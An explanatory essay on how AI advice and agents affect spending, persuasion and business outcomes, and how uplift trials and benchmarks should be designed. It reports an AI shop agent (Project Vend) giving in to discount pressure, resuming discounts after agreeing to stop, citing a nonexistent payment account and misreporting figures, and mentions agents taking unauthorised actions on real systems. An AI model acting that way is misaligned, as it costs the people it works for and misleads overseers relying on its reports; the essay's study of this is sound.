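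The shoppers who used AI also trusted it less than the others trusted the search, and found the task harder. Zac and Gal think the systems influenced spending partly by changing which products people saw. Trust seems to matter more when a model argues against someone's opinion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had first read that it was biased against their party. Warnings may therefore weaken the effect of a model's arguments without weakening the effect of which options it shows people.

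Influence can also be good for people. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied a US investment platform that introduced an AI assistant in November 2024. She could link investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the investors' later trades. After investors started using the assistant, their investment in index funds rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. The expected return they lost by diversifying too little fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among the least diversified investors.

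Choukhmane and colleagues had found that advice pushed their simulated savers in the same direction, but here people were trading with their own money. Baldinger compared investors who had adopted the assistant with others who hadn't yet, which removes influences that affect everyone, such as a market crash. But investors chose when to adopt it, and some may have started using it because they had already decided to tidy up their portfolios. The improvement is also in expected returns, so they may not have earned more yet.

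### The same advice given to many people

A popular model may give similar advice to millions of people, so its mistakes can affect many more households than a friend's. In a survey of 4,000 people by the data company JD Power, 40% had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months, according to WXXI News' *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026). The largest group of users was a little over budget and had some debt. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) puts the share at more than half of American and British adults, but without the three-month limit.

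Advice that is sensible for each person can have effects that none of them intended. Suppose 1,000 people work near the stall in Bassetlaw and each buys lunch twice a week. Four hundred of them ask a chatbot about their budget, and half of those give up one bought lunch a week. Local sales fall from 2,000 lunches a week to 1,800. If the stall was just breaking even at 45 flatbreads a day and its sales also fall by 10%, it now sells about 40 and loses money.

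If these 400 people had asked 400 different friends, some would have said to save and others to enjoy themselves, and much of the effect would have cancelled out. Advice from a single model doesn't cancel out like this. The inflation experiment measured individuals, so it can't show how large the combined effect is, but it shows that advice to cut back can change what people spend.

### Messages that do the work themselves

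An appeal for money works if the reader gives, and nobody has to carry out a plan. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model.

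Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, people who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The 14.7 pence difference between Claude and the canvasser (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1) came more from larger donations than from additional donors.

These donations were real but small, and they came from money that participants had only just received. AppcoUK's own campaigns for the charity had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. The canvassers might also do better on a doorstep than in this unfamiliar format, where they typed to strangers and could not paste in prepared text.

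Earlier experiments in the same project help explain the advantage. Several leading models argued for positions on British policy against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. They wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

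The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so, as with the index funds, success did not depend on being right. Participants were nearly as likely to suspect a truthful partner of making things up as an untruthful one.

Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 to keep or give away. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their choice.

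### How far do real campaigns reach?

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in conversations that typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes. A campaign first has to get past spam filters and account checks, then find people who will keep replying. Getting people to talk may matter more than skill in the conversation itself. In a hypothetical comparison, a model that raises 21.3 pence in each of 1,000 conversations collects £213, while canvassers who raise only 6.6 pence in each of 4,000 conversations collect £264.

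AI developers' misuse reports suggest that covert campaigns using AI have struggled to reach wide audiences. In April 2025, Anthropic described an apparently commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for several clients. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. That June, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told NPR that the operations his company had caught generally didn't get more engagement by using AI.

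These reports may understate the problem. A developer sees only the campaigns that use its own models, and probably catches the careless ones most easily. Counts of likes and replies also don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues write that by 2026, political campaigns and covert operations were reportedly using AI for two-way text conversations, which are much closer to what the experiments tested. But reports of their use are not evidence that they worked.

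Reach and persuasiveness are also partly linked. A canvasser can hold only a few conversations at a time, while a model can hold thousands if its operators can pay for them. This removes the shortage of staff that once limited large campaigns, but the operators still have to find willing readers.

### A shop that sold metal cubes at a loss

A model can also act through software without waiting for someone to follow its advice. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the stock, set prices, kept notes and talked to customers in the office chat. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler.

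The agent found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful items, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from buying many cubes to sell below cost.

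Employees also talked the agent into giving discounts and free goods. One of them pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. The agent agreed and said it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days. It had access to sales figures and a customer had explained the mistake, but it had no reliable way to turn a correct diagnosis into a lasting change in behaviour. Anthropic blames some of these failures on poor tools and limited memory, and suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests.

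### What made the shop profitable

For the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weekly losses largely disappeared. But Anthropic said the shop still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

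Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a fixed procedure that required the agent to look up costs and delivery times before answering a customer's request for a new product. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the offers became realistic. A separate agent for T-shirts and other branded goods also did well, perhaps because its job was clearly defined.

A manager agent was less successful. It cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of free items, but the number of refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have made money despite this manager, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. In one message, the manager reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and wrote that $12,287.25 remained,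 when the correct figure was $12,350.80.

Some mistakes would have been expensive outside a friendly office. The agents were ready to agree on a fixed price for a large delivery of onions in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent tried to hire a security officer for less than California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested both versions of the system also found ways to get free goods.

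It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the tools and instructions at the same time and its employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. There was also no human shopkeeper for comparison. Much of what a new business needs was in place from the start, including premises, starting money, labour and curious customers. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can keep a small shop going with a great deal of human support, but not whether it could start one.

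### Agents outside the office

People now use consumer agents to act for them without a team of engineers monitoring the agents. Meta says more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent within about six weeks of its launch. Lindsey's agent helped with the refund and made phone calls for him. It cancelled one subscription and negotiated a lower price for another, which saves him about $500 a year. NEPM notes that his agent was useful because he had let it read his emails, and that he keeps more sensitive matters elsewhere.

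Surveys show that shoppers are becoming more comfortable with agents but still prefer to take the last step, completing the purchase, themselves. In PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt*, only 16% of American consumers surveyed between July and September 2026 were interested in letting AI manage their money directly, down from 20% in autumn 2025. Even among the heaviest users, the figure was 41%. Anthropic took the same precaution with its shop, where the agent had no access to a payment system and had to check with a person before buying anything.

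Such precautions don't always hold, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had taken unauthorised actions on real systems.

### Is a system that only writes text harmless?

A language model agent acts by writing text, just as a model does when it gives a plan. To change a price, the agent writes a short instruction in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out. Some people argue that a language model can't do harm by itself because a person has to decide whether to act on its text, but software can carry out an agent's instructions without that decision. The same model could answer questions in a chat window or run a checkout, depending on what people have connected it to.

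In a chat window, a person makes the decision, but the text can still help cause it. Nobody forced participants to choose the worse index fund, but many of those who did would have chosen the better one if the chatbot had promoted it instead.

The argument is right that other people often have to cooperate, which gives them a chance to refuse. The store could have turned down Lindsey's second request, and Anthropic's staff could stop a purchase. But this protection depends on someone noticing the problem. The onion contract would have gone ahead if nobody in the office had known about an obscure law.

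### Is a good plan already power?

The medical trial is evidence against the view that whoever has a good plan has most of what they need, since many participants had the right diagnosis in front of them and didn't use it. Knowledge gives people power over an outcome when it is what they lack. A trader who has a trailer, a pitch and loyal customers but sets the wrong price may need only one sentence of advice.

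A better version of the argument is that a model can help with the other conditions as well. It can draft a loan application, explain a licence form and suggest how to win over a reluctant landlord. Suppose the woman in Bassetlaw has a plan that is 80% likely to be sound, a 50% chance of raising enough money and a 50% chance of getting the cooperation she needs. If these are independent, her chance of success is 20%. If a model raises her chances of getting the money and the cooperation to 70% each, her chance of success rises to about 39%, although the plan is no better.

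This help has limits, because even a persuasive letter won't let her trade on a street where the council prohibits it. It may also favour people who already have advantages. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that large companies, political campaigns and governments could gain the most from persuasive AI, since they can pay for the best systems and already spend heavily on influencing people. A catering chain that asked for the same nine-step plan would already have the trailer, the insurance and staff to deal with the council.

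## Which tests can tell a plausible plan from real uplift?

Evidence about a model that advises food traders can come from an exam on food law, a café owner's opinion or three months of takings. The exam tests only what the model knows, while the takings depend on everything that happens from the first question to the last day of trading. The table starts with the tests that cover the least of this process.

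| Test | What a good result supports | How it can mislead | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | The model knows relevant facts | Nobody had to think of the question or use the answer | High to build, low to repeat |
| Ratings by experts or another model | The plan is plausible | Long, orderly answers look better, and some faults appear only in practice | Hours of expert time, or very little for a model |
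| Mechanical validator | The plan is executable, and works in the world that the file describes | The file may leave out a rule or a fact | Low once someone has written the file |
| Simulation | The plan works if real people and markets behave like the simulated ones | Simulated people obey advice and describe problems differently | Moderate to build, low to repeat |
| Execution study | One source's plans work better than another's when these people carry them out | Users did not have to obtain or choose the plan | Days or weeks of work per plan |
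| Trial on a realistic task | The model changes what these people achieve at this task | The task may leave out money, customers or officials | Many participants for hours or weeks |
| Field trial | The model changes real results for this group | Luck can hide a useful effect, and the model may be out of date by the end | Many participants for months |
| Records of real use | People ask for certain things and then do certain things | People who use a model differ from those who don't | Low for the company that holds the records |

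Records of real use cover the whole path from plan to result, but they are weaker evidence of uplift than a trial because they don't show what would have happened without the model. The *AI Evidence Playbook* from J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, makes this point about the usage and performance data that AI systems generate. A company can learn more from its records if it introduces a product in stages and randomly chooses who gets it first. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift studies, and one researcher told them that companies often release products in stages anyway but underuse this opportunity.

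### What a benchmark score measures

Developers used to cite models' below-expert scores on biology benchmarks as evidence that the models were not dangerous. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, explains in a 2026 post for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that this argument stopped working once models outscored experts. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But high scores don't show whether a beginner could do anything with the answers.

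A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. About half of the papers offered some evidence that the benchmark measured the ability in its title. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so for the rest it is hard to tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

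One way to check a benchmark is to compare it with others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two conditions that psychologists use: tests of the same ability should agree (*convergent validity*), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). For example, two tests of planning should rank models in roughly the same order. If a test of elegant writing also produces that order, the planning tests may be rewarding style.

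In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings from benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, were often as similar as rankings from benchmarks for the same ability. Some rankings were similar more because the benchmarks shared a format, such as multiple choice, than because they shared a subject. The ranking from one well-known test of social bias was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

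Despite these results, the scores still carry some information, because a model that is better at almost everything will lead most rankings and may well write better plans too. But a high score is then evidence of general ability, and only weak evidence of a particular skill such as noticing that a trailer needs overnight storage. The most useful check of a planning benchmark would be to have people carry out each model's plans and see whether their results rank the models in the same order as the benchmark does.

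### Separating the plan from the person

A trader's skill can affect the results enough to hide whether the plan was good. Researchers can test the plans themselves by randomly assigning plans from different sources to people who don't know where they came from, as the Stanford team did with research ideas.

Each idea there went to only one researcher. This is enough to compare the two sources on average, but when a single idea fails, nobody can tell whether the idea or the researcher was at fault. If several people carry out each plan, the two become easier to separate. In this invented example, experienced traders and beginners follow both a model's plan and a café owner's plan, and the table shows how many flatbreads they sell a day:

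| | Experienced trader | Beginner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's plan | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Café owner's plan | 45 | 35 | 40 |

If only experienced traders had used the model's plan and only beginners had used the café owner's, the model's plan would appear better, by 50 to 35. With an equal mix of people, the café owner's plan is better, by 40 to 35. The full table also shows that the better plan depends on who uses it.

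To hide the source of the plans, someone has to rewrite them in one style without adding the missing steps. The people who carry them out have to record every change they make, because otherwise they may fix the worst plans without reporting it. They will also have questions, which both a model and a café owner could answer. A go-between could pass on written questions and return the answers after the same delay, so that the speed of a reply doesn't reveal its source.

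An execution study still doesn't measure uplift, because the participants receive a finished plan. The medical trial showed that a lot can go wrong before people have one, so researchers need a separate trial in which people use the model themselves.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon, distinguishes help with writing a plan from help with improving one. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) One group wrote plans with a model. A second used only public tools such as a search engine. A third also wrote plans with only public tools, then revised them with the model on another day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

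The comparison between people who wrote with and without the model is sound. The estimate for revision is weaker because it compares the third group's revised plans with its own first drafts, and people often improve a draft when they get another day to work on it. A group that revised without the model would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

Graders sometimes rated the instructions in plans written with the model as highly as an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed a substantial improvement over public tools for only one of the four types of weapon. Good instructions are therefore weak evidence of uplift, even when uplift is measured only by a written document.

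### Compared with what?

Suppose that in one town, 36% of new stalls cover their costs when the owner has this year's model, compared with 33% with last year's model, 30% with a search engine and 40% with two hours of an experienced trader's time. The new model's uplift is then 3, 6 or minus 4 percentage points, depending on the comparison.

None of these comparisons suits every purpose. A company that wants to know what a release will add should compare it with models that people can already use. But if every study compares a model only with the one before it, five releases could each add 3 points without causing alarm, for a total of 15. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem. Keeping one fixed comparison, such as web search without AI, shows the total, although fewer people search that way each year.

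People in the comparison group may also use AI when they aren't supposed to. If a model adds 10 points and a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses it with the same benefit, the measured difference falls to 8 points. Interviewees suggested locking down laptops, keeping the groups apart, and letting people admit to cheating at the end without losing their pay. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change Hong and colleagues' conclusions.

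### How well people use the model

A trial's results depend on both the model's abilities and its users' skill at drawing them out, which researchers call elicitation. Elicitation includes asking good questions, following up and uploading photographs. A trial with untrained users can show how much the model helps people now. To estimate how much it could help after a few years of practice, researchers need a group with much more training, and they should report that group's results separately.

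Training participants can also bias a comparison. If only the people with the model get a lesson, nobody can tell whether the lesson or the model caused any difference in results. Hong and colleagues avoided this by teaching everyone before assigning the groups.

Refusals can also distort a result, as they may have done in RAND's early exercise with attack plans. A developer has to test the model without safeguards to learn what happens if someone gets around them, and with safeguards to estimate what ordinary users will get. Researchers should also use the same version throughout a study, which is difficult when they depend on a company's online service. One interviewee said a model began refusing more requests after an update, while researchers were preparing a study.

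A test's results depend as much on who takes part as on how they are trained. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum level of education for most of their tasks. For chemistry, participants needed at least one college-level course but could not have a chemistry degree. The results apply to people within those limits and may not hold for professionals or complete beginners.

An average can also hide opposite effects in different subgroups, as it did for the Kenyan businesses. Researchers who expect this have to plan a larger study, because detecting a difference between two equal-sized subgroups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

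### What to measure, and who should know

Final success is usually what matters, but it may be so rare that researchers learn little from measuring it. Partial progress is more common and shows where people get stuck, but it can lead to a different conclusion. In the Active Site trial, people with models were ahead at almost every intermediate step, but no more of them finished than people without models. Researchers should therefore name final success as the main result in advance and report the intermediate steps alongside it. If they choose the main result afterwards, they may be tempted to pick the more striking one.

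Participants will know whether they have a chatbot, so *blinding* (hiding who is in which group) can only be partial. Someone who expects a lot from AI may try harder, or give up sooner when it disappoints her. But the people who judge the results don't need to know which group each result came from. At Active Site, two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed those from both groups together.

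It also helps to keep the analysts from knowing which group each participant was in. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial had ended because they decided the original was unrealistic. They did this before they learned the group assignments. Otherwise, readers might suspect them of choosing a mark that favoured one side.

### How many people a trial needs

The *power* of a trial is the chance that it will find a statistically significant difference if there really is one of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, so even a well-planned trial will miss such a difference one time in five.

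Suppose that 5% of people succeed at a task without a model and 10% succeed with it. If p₁ and p₂ are these two success rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For these success rates:

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 431

A slightly more careful version of the formula, which the table uses, gives 435, or 870 people in total. The formula squares the difference between the success rates, so halving that difference makes the necessary trial about four times as large.

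| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 5% | 15% | 141 |
| 30% | 36% | 963 |
| 30% | 40% | 356 |
| 30% | 45% | 163 |

The invented food-stall trial, with 100 people in each group and success rates of 30% and 36%, was therefore far too small. Many real studies are small too. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With two groups of 55 and a success rate of 5% without the model, a study could reliably detect an improvement only if the model raised that rate to about 23%. Studies that score participants, instead of only passing or failing them, can use fewer people.

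For the Active Site trial, with about 77 people in each group and a success rate of 6.6% without a model, the formula requires a success rate of about 22% with one. Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement, which lowers the required rate to about 20%, roughly triple the rate without a model. When planning the trial, they assumed that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people in each group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. The trial was too small because far fewer people succeeded than they had expected.

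If models raised the success rate from 6.6% to 12.4%, we would expect about five successes without models and nine or ten with them. But by chance, the first group could have anywhere from two to nine successes, and the second from four to fifteen. These ranges overlap so much that a single trial would often miss the increase. Hong and colleagues put the chance of detecting it at about 36%, compared with 73% for a rise to about 17.5%.

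When a small trial finds a significant difference, it tends to overestimate the effect. If five people had succeeded without models in the trial by Hong and colleagues, at least 13 would have had to succeed with them for the difference to be significant. The measured success rate would then have been about 2.6 times as high with models, even if their true effect was only to double it. This is one reason to treat first results with caution. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that when social scientists repeat published studies, the new effects are typically less than half as large as the originals.

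The guidelines therefore recommend a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI and call weaker results "suggestive". At this level, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires about 738 people in each group.

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the small pilot at Los Alamos, argue instead that statistical power and hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, because regulators don't currently need a single yes or no. They prefer a detailed description of how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions are useful for finding problems like the missing red button. But companies need to know roughly how large the effect is to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. A descriptive study of only ten people can't provide that estimate.

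### A year of work for one result

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti says this is comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, which he puts at about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A benchmark is much cheaper than a trial to rerun on a new model, but he points out that models often beat the experts' scores within months, and the benchmark can then no longer help rule out danger.

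The trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 870 people would cost nearly $11 million. That estimate is probably too high, because Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, but a larger trial would still need more laboratory space and more paid hours.

He thinks the bigger obstacle is finding people who can run such trials well. Four people worked on this one full-time for more than a year. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues gave participants two new models partway through to keep the trial more up to date, so the result doesn't measure the effect of any one model.

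### What the experts expected

Trials are slow, so it would be useful if experts could predict their results. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this before the Active Site results were known, by surveying 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey. The table compares some of the median forecasts with the result.

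| | Complete the core tasks with the internet only | Complete them with models as well |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the result, although they know the work best. Perhaps they have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so they may have come last partly by chance.

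The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would finish, but they may have been right about how much models help in relative terms. Their median forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial's 95% interval for this ratio extended to 2.62.

Forecasts are still worth collecting before a trial. They make it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious, and they can show which results would change people's minds. When forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. After learning the actual results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them.

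They also expected 7% of people with models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If they are right, another trial of the same size would probably find no significant difference in either year.

### Using slow trials to check quick tests

Righetti proposes running a detailed trial perhaps every six months and using the results to interpret benchmark scores, so that developers could keep using benchmarks for each release. He limits this to models whose release the developer can partly undo, for example by tightening the safeguards on an online service. This excludes downloadable models, because a company can't recall copies that people already have.

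Suppose three models score 40, 55 and 70 on a benchmark, and their uplifts in trials are 1, 2 and 8 percentage points. Developers would have reason to look more closely at any new model that scores above 55. If the uplifts were instead 3, 2 and 3 points, they could infer little from a higher score. One trial of one model can't distinguish these cases because it yields only one score and one uplift.

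Righetti says it is easy to add another model to a trial once the participants are there. That is true if every participant may use all the models, but the trial then measures only the models' combined effect. Measuring three models separately against a shared comparison group takes four groups, or 1,740 participants at 435 per group.

Smaller trials could be combined instead. Six trials with 75 people in each group add up to 450 per group, enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. At two trials a year, this would take three years, and the result would average over models that had changed a great deal. The link between benchmark scores and uplift could also change, because people get better at using models and benchmark questions end up in training data. The trials would therefore have to continue for as long as developers relied on the benchmark.

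### A protocol for the food stall

The following plan would test whether a model helps people like the woman in Bassetlaw. Its 30% baseline is invented, so a pilot would have to measure the real one first.

| Part of the trial | Choice |
|---|---|
| Participants | 1,260 adults in England with some savings who want to open their first food stall |
| Training | A two-hour lesson in using language models for everyone, before chance decides the groups |
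| Model group | 630 people with one fixed version of the model, including web search and images |
| Comparison group | 630 people who agree to use websites, books and friends, but no chatbots |
| Main result | The stall opens within six months and covers its costs in its third month |
| Other results | Money gained or lost after a year, and steps completed, such as registration and the first sale |
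| Assessment | Accountants who don't know the groups check takings and receipts |
| Safety | An independent committee can stop the trial if one group is losing much more money |
| Published in advance | The main result, the analysis, and forecasts from traders and forecasters |

The trial is meant to detect a rise in success rate from 30% to 40%, which would normally take 356 people in each group. But researchers can't keep the comparison group from using chatbots for months. If a fifth of that group uses one and benefits from it, the group's success rate will be 32%, and the trial will need 564 people in each group. A further 66 allow for people who stop answering. Asking participants about their AI use every month, with no penalty for admitting it, would show whether a fifth was a good guess.

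The main result counts anyone who never opens a stall as unsuccessful. This penalizes a model that rightly talks someone out of a hopeless idea, so the researchers also record how much money each person gained or lost. Someone who keeps her £4,000 has done better than someone who spends it on a trailer and closes after three months.

Participants' businesses should also be far enough apart that they don't take one another's customers. Participants should join throughout the year and be randomly assigned to groups separately each month, so that one group doesn't open mostly in winter.

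Researchers could use the same trial to check cheaper tests. Café owners would rate the first plan each person in the model group received, without knowing how that person's stall turned out. With hundreds of ratings and results, the researchers could see whether stalls with highly rated plans did better. They could do the same with a checklist of legal requirements, such as the 28-day registration rule.

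A smaller execution study would separate the effect of the plan from the skill of the person carrying it out. For each of 20 pitches, the model writes one plan and an experienced trader writes another. A beginner and a practised caterer each follow both plans, using a borrowed trailer and spending two weeks on each plan. Neither knows who wrote which plan. This gives 80 runs, four at each pitch. The runs go in random order, because later ones may benefit from customers who came to earlier ones.

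The researchers should also decide beforehand how they will describe an unclear result. Suppose they can follow 567 people in each group, and 36% succeed with the model and 32% without it. The estimated uplift is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 1.5 points to a gain of about 9.5. They should report the estimate and both ends of the interval, not just "no significant difference".
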